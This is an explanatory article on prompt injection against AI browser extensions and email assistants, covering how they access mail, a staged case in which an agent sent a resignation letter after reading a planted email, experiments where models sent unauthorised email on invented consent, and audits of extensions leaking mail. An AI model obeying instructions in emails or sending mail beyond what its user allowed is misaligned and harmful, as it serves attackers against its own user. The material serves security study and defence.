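# Prompt injection through AI browser extensions that read and draft email

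## How a browser extension reads email and drafts a reply

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text the model will read, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it as though it came from the user. Email is an easy place to try this because anyone who knows an address can put text in its owner's inbox. Many people now install browser extensions that summarise, search or draft replies to their email, and each of these tasks starts with a model reading what someone else wrote.

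A language model is a program that continues text. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), an audit of ten popular assistant extensions, explains that the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the model picks tokens partly by chance, the same input can produce different answers, so an attack may work once and fail the next time.

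A model's context is all the text and images it receives for one response, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email the software has fetched. The model has no other access to the mailbox, so it can't be misled by a message outside the context or leak that message's contents.

An AI extension is a browser add-on that passes page or mailbox content to a language model and shows the result or acts on it. A browser agent is an assistant that can read, click, type and navigate in the user's browser, and several current extensions are browser agents. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content the model will read, so that it serves the attacker instead of the user. It is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the assistant; the model reads the instructions while carrying out the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome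 is generally available* gives an example in which a user asks for draft replies to some emails, and a hidden instruction in one of them directs the model to forward the user's other emails to the attacker.

Whether a product could fail in that way depends first on how it gets access to the mail and what it can do with that access. There are three routes to the mail, and a single product may use more than one.

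### Reading the webmail page

Webmail is a web page, and the browser holds each page in memory as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. An extension can run its own code, called a content script, inside that page. *Content scripts*, in Google's developer documentation for Chrome, explains that these scripts can read the details of a page, change it, and pass information to their extension. Each script runs in what Chrome's developers call an isolated world, which keeps its variables separate from those of the page and of other extensions. But the page and the extensions all share the DOM, so this isolation doesn't stop an extension from reading the text of a message.

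Access depends on host permissions, which let an extension read and change pages on named websites or on all of them. The developer lists the sites in the manifest, a file that declares what the extension needs. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, a script that the manifest ties to particular sites can run there in Chrome without a separate host permission, though adding those sites still triggers a warning to the user. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, which covers an older version of the manifest, lists the warnings. For a single site, users are warned that the extension can read and change their data there. For all sites, the text is "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". An assistant that offers help on any page normally needs access to all sites, which includes webmail. Neither warning mentions email or that the data may go to a language model.

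Chrome also offers a narrower permission called activeTab. According to Google, it gives an extension temporary access to one tab after the user clicks the extension's icon or makes a similar gesture, and Chrome shows no warning for it at installation. The access lasts until the user closes the tab or moves to a different site. On a webmail site, an extension that the user clicks while reading one thread should therefore also be able to read the next thread the user opens in that tab.

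An extension that reads the page this way can give the model only what the page has loaded, which is usually the open thread and perhaps a list of senders and subject lines. The rest of the mailbox isn't available until the user opens it. An HTML email, like any web page, can also contain text that the browser doesn't display. MDN's *Node*, an entry in a standard reference for web developers, compares two properties for reading text from the DOM. The textContent property returns the text of every element, including hidden ones, while innerText takes the page's styling into account and leaves hidden elements out. The developer's choice between them can therefore determine whether the model reads text that the user cannot see. Some extensions don't make this choice, since Vekaria and colleagues found that assistants often sent the full DOM to the developers' servers. Using innerText is only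 a partial remedy, because it still returns quoted messages far down the thread that nobody scrolls down to read.

An extension with permission to change the page can fill in the reply box and also press the buttons around it. The same Chrome permission covers both typing a draft and sending it, so the extension is limited to drafting only if its developer has built in that restriction.

### Connecting to the account

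The second route bypasses the web page. A mail provider such as Google offers an interface that lets other companies' software fetch and create messages once the user has signed in and agreed to a list of permissions called scopes. A connector is an authorised link of this kind between an assistant and a mailbox or other account.

Google publishes the scopes for Gmail and sorts them into three tiers according to how much they expose. These are the ones that matter most for an assistant that reads and drafts:

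| Scope | What it allows | Google's tier |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.addons.current.message.action | View messages when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.addons.current.action.compose | Manage drafts and send email when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send email on the user's behalf | Sensitive |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted |
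| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, without permanent deletion that bypasses the trash | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | See and change settings and filters | Restricted |
| Full mailbox access | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted |

The add-ons in the first two rows are small programs that run inside Gmail, and their scopes apply only while the user is using the add-on.

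Google offers no scope for drafting alone. Both scopes that let software manage drafts also let it send email, so a developer who wants to save a reply in the user's drafts folder must also request permission to send. A vendor's claim that its assistant "only drafts" may well be true, but Google's permission system does not enforce that limit. A cautious developer can instead request read access only, show the reply as text, and let the user paste it in.

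Google requires extra verification for the restricted tier, plus a security assessment if the developer stores the data on servers or transmits it. Neither process checks the emails that later arrive in the mailbox.

An older Anthropic page describes the company's Gmail connector as read-only, with no ability to create, send or modify email. The current tool list, in Anthropic's *Gmail*, includes searching threads, fetching a whole thread, creating a draft, replying, forwarding, sending, moving messages to the trash and creating filters. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* adds that the model can open attachments of up to about 12 megabytes. By default the user must approve each reply, forward or new message. In Auto mode these can go out without approval unless an automated check flags them, and Anthropic states that the check can miss risky actions. A test of the read-only version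 would have found nothing worse than a misleading answer or a leak through a side channel, but a test now would also have to consider unauthorized sending of mail.

Through a connector, the model can draw on the whole mailbox, though in practice searches bring a few messages into its context at a time. The interface supplies each message as data, without an image of how it looks on screen. Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the developer's software converts that data into the model's input.

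### Operating the logged-in browser

The most general method is a browser agent, which uses the webmail site roughly as a person would. It needs no mail scopes because it works through the user's logged-in session, in which the site accepts the browser's requests as the user's own.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions behind one such agent. The scripting permission lets the model read the text of web pages, and the debugger permission lets it click buttons, type and take screenshots. Chrome built the debugger permission for developers who need to inspect and control pages. Google's reference lists broad access, including the DOM, the page itself, keyboard and mouse input, and the accessibility information that screen readers use. The permission works without host permissions, and installing an extension that has it brings up the warning "Read and change all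 your data on all websites", according to Google's list of warnings.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lets Codex, the company's coding agent, do tasks that need the user's signed-in browser. OpenAI names Gmail as one of the sites where it can be used. By default, Codex asks before it interacts with each new website, which it identifies by host name. This is a coarse control for email, because approving a webmail site covers every message on it, including messages that strangers send later. The extension's prompts also include a warning from OpenAI to treat page content as untrusted.

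An agent of this kind can take a screenshot of a page or read the page's text. A screenshot captures only what is visible. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* notes that anything visible in a tab where the model is working becomes part of the conversation, which could include a message the user had forgotten was open. The page's text can also include hidden text, and the same document warns that an email might contain invisible instructions for the model. With either method, the agent can search the mailbox, scroll, and open old messages. It can also move to other sites where the user is logged in, which no mail scope would permit.

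The extension can also do nearly anything the webmail site offers, from changing settings to sending email, within limits set by the vendor. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: one asks the user before each action (or, in the older side panel, asks for approval of a plan); another, the default in the current side panel, runs an automatic safety check and interrupts only when needed; and the third does neither. The guide also lists actions that are prohibited outright, including permanently deleting emails and "Completing instructions from emails or web content". The second of these is what a prompt injection tries to make the model do. Unlike a missing scope, that prohibition depends on the model and the checks around it recognising such instructions.

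### From "draft a reply to this" to a sent message

Suppose a user has a thread open in webmail, opens an assistant in the side panel, and types "draft a reply to this".

The software first has to get the contents of the email thread. A page-reading extension copies the thread from the page's DOM, while a connector fetches it from the mail provider. A browser agent reads the page, takes a screenshot, or does both. These methods can give different results for the same thread. For example, a collapsed message might be missing from the screenshot but present in the fetched version.

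Next the software assembles the context. It includes the developer's instructions, which the user does not normally see and which cover such things as the assistant's tone and the tools it may use. It then adds the user's five words and the email thread. A long thread contains text by more people than its list of senders suggests, because people quote earlier messages and forward things written by others. The software also adds attachments if the product opens them, and it may fetch other mail for background, such as last month's invoice or the message in which someone agreed to a date. The user wrote five words of this and the developer wrote about a page. Most of the rest is untrusted content, which means text or images that someone other than the user or the developer could have written.

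The extension then usually sends this bundle to a remote server, which generates the response. Nine of the ten extensions in the audit by Vekaria and colleagues worked this way.

The model outputs text, which may be the reply itself or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, such as a search of the mailbox. Anthropic says that in its extension, the model opens an email with a tool call and receives the email's content as the result. The result is added to the context, and the model runs again. One request from the user can set off many such rounds, so the context that produces the final draft may contain messages that the user did not have open, or in mind, when asking.

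A page script writes the draft into the reply box, while an agent clicks "Reply" and types it. Software with a connector creates the draft through the mail interface. Google's *Create and send draft emails* defines a draft as an unsent message with a special label. The software can replace the message inside a draft but can't edit it. A user who checks only the body of a draft leaves its recipients and subject line unchecked.

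Sending is a separate operation, and a careful user expects to control it. In the simplest arrangement, the user reads the draft and presses the send button. If the assistant has permission to send, Google's interface lets it send a stored draft unchanged or supply new content in the send request. The message sent could therefore differ from the one the user read in the drafts folder, unless the product shows the final version at the moment of approval. Nothing suggests that reputable products abuse this, but a claim that the user reviews the draft is incomplete unless it specifies which version the user sees and when.

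### Extensions, built-in assistants and mail programs

Extensions are one of several places where a model reads email. Assistants built into the browser do similar work, and mail programs have their own AI features, such as Google's Gemini in Gmail and Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook.

The main built-in example is Gemini in Chrome, which can draft Gmail messages. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that it receives the content of the current tab by default and that users can share up to ten more open tabs. When the user shares a page from Google Workspace, Google's suite of office applications, Gemini may access the account directly to use a whole document when the tab holds only part of it. The model may therefore have read more than the visible tab contains. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes a Gmail connection that lets the assistant find an old email with event details while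 helping to book a flight. The assistant is available on desktop computers and, according to Android Authority, is now reaching Android phones in the United States; subscribers to Google's paid AI plans also get auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks.

An AI feature inside a mail program needs no extension permission, because the program already has access to the mail. A program from another company may have broad access. Google's *Restricted Scopes* places IMAP, POP3 and SMTP, the older protocols that mail programs use to fetch and send messages, under the full-mailbox scope, which is the broadest.

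The Claude in Chrome extension began as a pilot in 2025 and is now generally available on every paid Claude plan, although some of Anthropic's help pages still label the Chrome version a beta. OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that Codex could work in Chrome, as Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* (2026) reported. OpenAI also has a ChatGPT extension, which began as a simple page reader and is now a side panel for questions about the site on screen, according to TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*. Smaller companies offer extensions such as Sider, Monica, Merlin and Harpa, which put their own interface on a large developer's model.

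OpenAI has discontinued or is discontinuing two products that researchers have examined. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the date its Atlas browser would stop working, and points users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that the agent of that name, which worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, is no longer available, and refers users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. Findings about either product describe software that people can no longer choose, even where its successor works in much the same way.

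The categories also overlap within single products. The side panel of Claude in Chrome can use the user's connectors, so one request might read the open page and then search the mailbox through Gmail's interface. Codex switches between dedicated integrations, Chrome and its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's built-in browser keeps separate state, while the Chrome extension works with the user's existing profile and signed-in session. If the user has never signed in to webmail in the built-in browser, an attacker has no inbox to reach there.

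How well evidence about one of these kinds of product applies to another depends on which part of the process it concerns. All of them put a stranger's text in a model's context beside the user's request. If a model obeys an instruction in a retrieved email during an experiment, that is reason for concern about any extension, browser or mail program that gives retrieved email to the same model. The products differ much more in how email reaches the model and what the model's output can do. A case in which a browser agent forwarded someone's mail is weak evidence about an extension that can only show text in a side panel, though that text could still deceive the person reading it. A vendor can also change either of these parts without changing the model, as Anthropic did when its connector went from reading mail to sending it.

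## Why drafting a reply exposes the model to a stranger's instructions

To draft a useful reply, an email assistant has to read the incoming message, which could come from anyone who knows the user's address. The model receives that message in the same context as the user's request, and nothing inside the model guarantees that it will treat the two differently. A stranger therefore has some chance of steering what the assistant writes or does, even without a bug in any particular product.

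Drafting a useful reply without exposing the model to the stranger's text is hard. An assistant that never read the message could offer only stock phrases. Restricting the assistant to messages from known contacts would help, but contacts quote and forward other people's text, and attackers sometimes take over a contact's account. Some experimental designs keep the stranger's text away from the model that decides what to do, but usually the same model reads the text and makes the decisions. Most of the disagreement is about whether, and how reliably, a model can learn to treat the user's words and the stranger's words differently.

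### A supplier asks for a delivery date

Suppose a supplier writes that an order is ready and asks which day next week the warehouse can receive it. The user types "draft a reply to this". A good assistant finds a suitable day, perhaps in an earlier message, and drafts a reply offering that day.

The assistant supplied a date because the user wanted a reply, and a reply to this message needs a date. It did what the supplier asked, but it was not obeying the supplier. If the user had asked for a summary, the assistant should only have reported that the supplier wants a delivery date. The right response to the same sentence therefore depends on what the user asked for.

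This is why a sentence phrased as an instruction isn't necessarily an attack. Work email is largely people asking each other to confirm, send, approve and forward things. A filter that deleted every request from incoming mail would delete the question that the reply has to answer. Harmless requests can also affect more than the body of the reply. The supplier might ask the user to copy in a colleague at the depot. Most people would do so without a thought, but it changes who receives the email, which an attacker might also want to do. Whether to comply depends on who the colleague is and what the reply contains.

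Anthropic's constitution, a public document describing how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and similar material as information and need not obey them. In the constitution's example of a shared email, Claude should not follow the email's instructions directly, but should take their presence into account when acting on guidance from the people it works for. This rule fits the supplier case well, but it describes the behaviour Anthropic is aiming for and doesn't show how often Claude achieves it.

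### The out-of-office reply that became a resignation

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates the failure in a product that was in use at the time. The agent mode of Atlas, OpenAI's discontinued browser, could click and type in the user's logged-in session. In the demonstration, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on that task, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply.

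The resignation attack was a test that OpenAI staged after its own automated attacker found the exploit, so nobody lost a job. OpenAI had trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, so it learned from its successes and failures. It could propose an injection, try it on a simulated copy of the agent, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers have a harder job because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's reasoning. But the automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI's post gives no success rate for the resignation attack.

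The user in this demonstration asked only for an out-of-office notice, which doesn't depend on anything a stranger wrote. The agent read the attacker's email because it was in the inbox, so an attack doesn't have to be in the message the user is answering.

The user had also asked only for a draft. OpenAI writes that it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, but it doesn't mention a confirmation step in its written account of the demonstration.

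OpenAI responded by training a new version of the model against the attacks it had found, strengthening the surrounding safeguards, and giving the new model to all Atlas users. It also conceded that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to give the agent specific tasks rather than broad requests to go through their email and do whatever is needed, because hostile content can more easily influence an agent that has wide latitude.

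### Why the model offers no guarantee

Web developers solved a problem that looks similar. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a careless site pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type another command and the database will run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because he thought both came from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

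David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar remedy exists. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In David C's view, filtering for injections, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking which text is data all try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make.

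David C suggests thinking of the model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully fix a language model and should therefore reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An email assistant reading a stranger's message could then use only the tools its user would give that stranger.

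Developers use special markers to label which text in the model's context comes from the developer, which from the user, and which from a tool such as a mailbox search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the model processing every token through the same attention mechanism, the operation by which each position draws information from others. A label is one more input to that mechanism, so it may influence the model's output but isn't guaranteed to.

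Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues ask how well any observer could tell, from the model's internal numbers at some point, whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

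P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of possible values. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same values equally often, and 1 if their values never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even a perfect observer would be wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap at all.

The model's attention adds up contributions from many positions in the text, so a stranger's words enter the same sum that leads to a decision such as calling a tool. An attacker can also express the same content in unlimited ways, and no finite amount of training covers them all. Pant and colleagues conclude that the decisions of such a model can't be guaranteed to stay the same when someone merely re-encodes an untrusted message.

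The proof is weakest for the model's later layers, where it matters most. The values certainly overlap in the initial embeddings, but later layers combine each word with its position and surroundings, and could in principle carry a reliable record of where the word came from. Pant and colleagues assume that the values in those layers overlap, but don't prove it. Their theorem also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model authorises actions, or in which the architecture prevents untrusted text from reaching the decision.

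Even if we accept the assumption, the result is about guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. A model that followed the instructions in one hostile email in a billion would fail the standard, as would a model that followed them in half. Only experiments can show which of the two a real assistant is closer to.

### Whether training can teach the difference

Defenders of these products argue, reasonably, that language models might learn to distinguish the user's requests from a stranger's. Models already learn many distinctions that no engineer built into them, such as those between questions and statements or sarcasm and praise.

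Evidence suggests that training helps. *LLMON* (2026) describes a markup language that labels which parts of a context are instructions to carry out and which are data. Training models on examples in this format, some with distracting instructions mixed in, raised their accuracy at carrying out the marked instruction above 83%. That still leaves errors in up to about one case in six, and a distracting instruction is easier to withstand than an attack that someone keeps rewriting until it works.

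Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, discusses a much stronger result for coding agents. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models were running in auto mode, so the result reflects an automatic check on actions as well as training. This is good news, but even if every attempt had been independent and typical of real attacks, no successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. A year earlier, in *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) had expected that nobody could build a safe agentic browser extension.

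*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two things a model might learn from such training. The model might learn to recognise that a passage came from a web page or an email, and decline to obey it however it is worded. Or it might learn to recognise passages that resemble attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar attack could still work.

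Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different source labels and trained a simple classifier to read the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave four models text that real users had written, but labelled it as tool output. Despite the label, the classifier rated the text as 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and never more than 20% likely to be tool output. The models' internal representation of the text's source depended more on how the text sounded than on its label.

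Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's activity least resembled its response to user text, and 70% when it resembled it most. The classifiers covered only openly available models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may be better at tracking where text comes from. For the models tested, the finding explains why a defence can do well against familiar attacks and poorly against new ones. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which adaptive attacks beat most of twelve published defences, including all three that relied on training, more than 90% of the time.

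### Claims that the assistant cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that knowing who wrote each sentence wouldn't be enough to protect a model, even if training made it perfect at this. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The mention of approval is a statement of fact, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An assistant that ignores all such statements will ignore genuine approvals too.

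Their account borrows from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a transfer of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. On this view, a prompt injection misrepresents one of these details, for example by claiming a permission that the user never gave. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

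Suppose an attacker invents a department head's approval for a refund, and everything the assistant can check looks the same as it would if the approval were real. The assistant then has the same probability p of acting on the request in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them must be ½ or more, whatever policy the assistant follows.

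The proof is not specific to language models, since a human secretary with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. It applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not shown that one exists in every deployment. A reliable check removes the ambiguity, and one of the checks they suggest is consulting the user. An assistant can do this if it shows its user a draft and waits, but not if it works unattended.

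To test how well current models judge such cases, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while in the other, the sender only mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters built to detect injections scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing would score 0.5. Neither version contained the stock phrases that such filters look for.

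The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary. Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so the replies were mostly due to the models' general tendency to send email without permission. In a separate test with 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about 54.6% of them, while the original model warned about 89.8%.

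Attackers succeeded far more often when they could revise their emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to another copy acting as the assistant. After repeated rounds of revision, the attacker obtained an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The successful attack emails most often included invented evidence of the user's consent, which the assistant treated as coming from the user. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, without further revision.

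These numbers come from an experiment in which the assistant had standing instructions to send email directly whenever that seemed appropriate, without writing a draft first or asking the user. This removed the draft-and-approval step that a drafting extension relies on. The results are therefore strong evidence about the judgement of an unattended agent, but much weaker evidence about a tool that can only propose text.

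Some of the failures happened without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unapproved request to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. This suggests that vague instructions from users are part of the problem.

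### Limiting what a successful injection can do

If no one can promise that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, it matters how much damage the model could do by following them. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data when an assistant combines three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the theft. Loading an image or showing a link for the user to click can send information to an attacker, just as an email can.

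Email makes this combination unusually easy to reach, because a mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. An assistant that can search the whole mailbox meets two of the three conditions before it writes anything. The third is a way to send data out, which Willison considers by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

Data theft isn't the only danger, however. OpenAI's resignation letter revealed no secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers this kind of harm as well. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

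- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam message tries to turn against its user. The developer could let Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, so that the spam never enters the model's context. The developer could also run it in a test environment with no real data. A third option is to let it read all mail but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

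Having the user check each draft is the natural safeguard for a tool that drafts replies. Restricting recipients helps less than it might seem, because a reply to a stranger's email goes to that stranger. If the draft contained a private detail from another thread and the user missed it, the user would send that detail to the stranger. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the user reads, and Meta itself mentions people who blindly confirm a warning. Willison reports that in another Anthropic study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had slipped into a coding session. Someone reading a short email may well be more attentive than someone approving a long series of commands.

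Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers actions as well as theft, but he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled an agent "safe" if it combined untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things. He pointed out that such an agent can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the agent was supposed to have no access to any system that mattered. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

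The rule also doesn't cover harm done through advice, as Meta acknowledges by listing misinformation among the outcomes the rule doesn't prevent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which a seller controlled only the text attached to its own offer. The seller couldn't see the user's private information, and the assistant, GPT-5, gained no new powers. Even so, hidden instructions in that text led the assistant to promote the offer and to justify it with what it knew about the user. The share of users who chose the offer rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in the most affected of three test environments and 33.7 in the least affected. The experiment shows that an outsider can redirect an assistant's advice, but the users were also language models, and real people might be harder to persuade.

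## Audits of AI extensions, and attacks by other extensions

An AI extension can expose a mailbox even without a malicious email. It sends what it reads to its developer, who may be untrustworthy, and another extension in the same browser may be able to send it commands.

### What ten popular assistants sent

Vekaria and colleagues searched the Chrome Web Store for assistants that could answer alongside a Google search, chat about any web page in a sidebar, and summarise a page. They chose the ten with the most installations, which ranged from Sider, with 4 million, to Copilot: AI Assistant, with 30,000. They did not consider email when choosing, but a user could ask any of the ten to summarise a webmail thread.

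To see what data left the browser, the researchers ran a laptop's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the computer and the internet. They set Chrome to trust the proxy, which let it decrypt and record all the traffic. Then they visited 20 websites, half public and half private, including Gmail, a university health portal and a bank. On each site they asked the assistant for a summary and then for a detail on the page. They tested ten assistants this way, for a total of 200 tests.

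Harpa collected the full DOM on all 20 sites. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica also extracted content from every site, including email addresses and full email threads. Merlin also captured what the user had typed into forms, such as a Social Security number on a tax-refund page. TinaMind never captured a whole page, apparently because it mainly read the part visible on screen and often failed to read even that correctly.

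The assistants' answers didn't reliably show what they had sent. ChatGPT for Google and MaxAI, for example, both extracted the Gmail page but left out details when answering questions about it. A user might have concluded from those answers that the assistant couldn't read the email properly, even though the developer or the model company already had the text.

The developers' servers usually passed the page content to a language model from a company such as OpenAI, while ChatGPT for Google sent requests straight to ChatGPT through the user's own account. Some extensions also sent information to companies not involved in producing answers. MaxAI and Harpa sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company that also offers replays of users' sessions, and Merlin sent the user's typed questions to Google Analytics. A question like "did the clinic confirm my appointment?" reveals something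 private even if the email itself is not sent.

Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant also stored the user's entire chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question. If an earlier chat contained a summary of an email, the extension would send that summary again when the user asked about something unrelated.

To summarise a page, Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it couldn't see private mail. That is good protection, but it also means an assistant built this way can't help with a reply to an email. Wiseone's extension asked for consent on each new website, which at least lets a user keep it out of webmail.

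These differences make permissions a weak guide to risk. All ten assistants offered to work on any page, so a count of extensions by permission level would probably put Perplexity's and Merlin's in the same group. Yet Perplexity's avoided private pages, while Merlin's collected even form entries.

Vekaria and colleagues list the kinds of data that each developer disclosed collecting, and only three of the ten developers mentioned personal communications. Merlin and MaxAI, which both collected full email threads, disclosed neither personal communications nor website content. Harpa's formal disclosure included website content, but its Chrome Web Store page also stated "we do not collect or sell userdata".

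The researchers then tested whether the assistants built up a profile of the user. They posed as a rich millennial man from southern California with an interest in horses, and asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about him. Sider and Monica answered correctly about his age group and interests after he had browsed ten relevant pages, but they gave the same answers in a control run with no browsing, so the browsing test is no evidence of profiling. The evidence from summaries is stronger. Copilot: AI Assistant answered no to everything in the control run, but after summarising the ten pages it got his location and interests right, even in a new tab. An assistant that summarises email could presumably pick up facts about its user in the same way.

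An audit of this kind is good evidence of what an extension can read and where it sends the data. But the traffic doesn't show how long a developer keeps an email, whether staff read it, or whether someone later steals it from the server. So the audit can't show how often harm follows, and everything Vekaria and colleagues found is compatible with a low rate of harm. They also tested particular versions of each extension, and a developer can change what an extension sends with a single update.

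### Fake assistants that take the mail themselves

Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes about 30 malicious Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants, many under names such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. LayerX, a browser security company, published the research, and Underhill (2026) covered it that February in *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*. The extensions looked like separate products but shared the same code, permissions and servers. Several carried the "Featured" label in Chrome's store.

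Each extension's interface was a web page loaded from the operator's server and displayed over the site the user was viewing. The operator could therefore change what the extension did at any time without submitting an update for Google to review. Fifteen of the extensions also contained Gmail-specific code that read the text of the open conversation and sometimes the user's draft. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent that text to the operator's servers.

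This theft needs no prompt injection, because the assistant itself sends the email text to its operator. The user installs the assistant, gives it access to the mail, and asks it to read messages. The operator would receive the text even if the model could resist every injected instruction.

These extensions would be hard to tell from legitimate ones by their traffic alone, because Vekaria and colleagues found well-known assistants sending full email threads to their developers' servers for the same stated purpose. The stronger evidence against this group is that it used other companies' brand names, and its website had no working features and no clear owner. Also, after Google removed one of the extensions in February 2025, an identical copy appeared two weeks later under a new name.

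The figure of 260,000 users may count some people twice, because it appears to include both the removed extension, with 80,000 installs, and its replacement, with 50,000. It also covers the whole group, and Kahllon gives no separate total for the 15 extensions with Gmail code. The three with "email" or "Gmail" in their names had fewer than 2,000 installs in total, but some of the 15 did not appear to be email tools. The code shows that email text left the browser, but not what the operator did with it.

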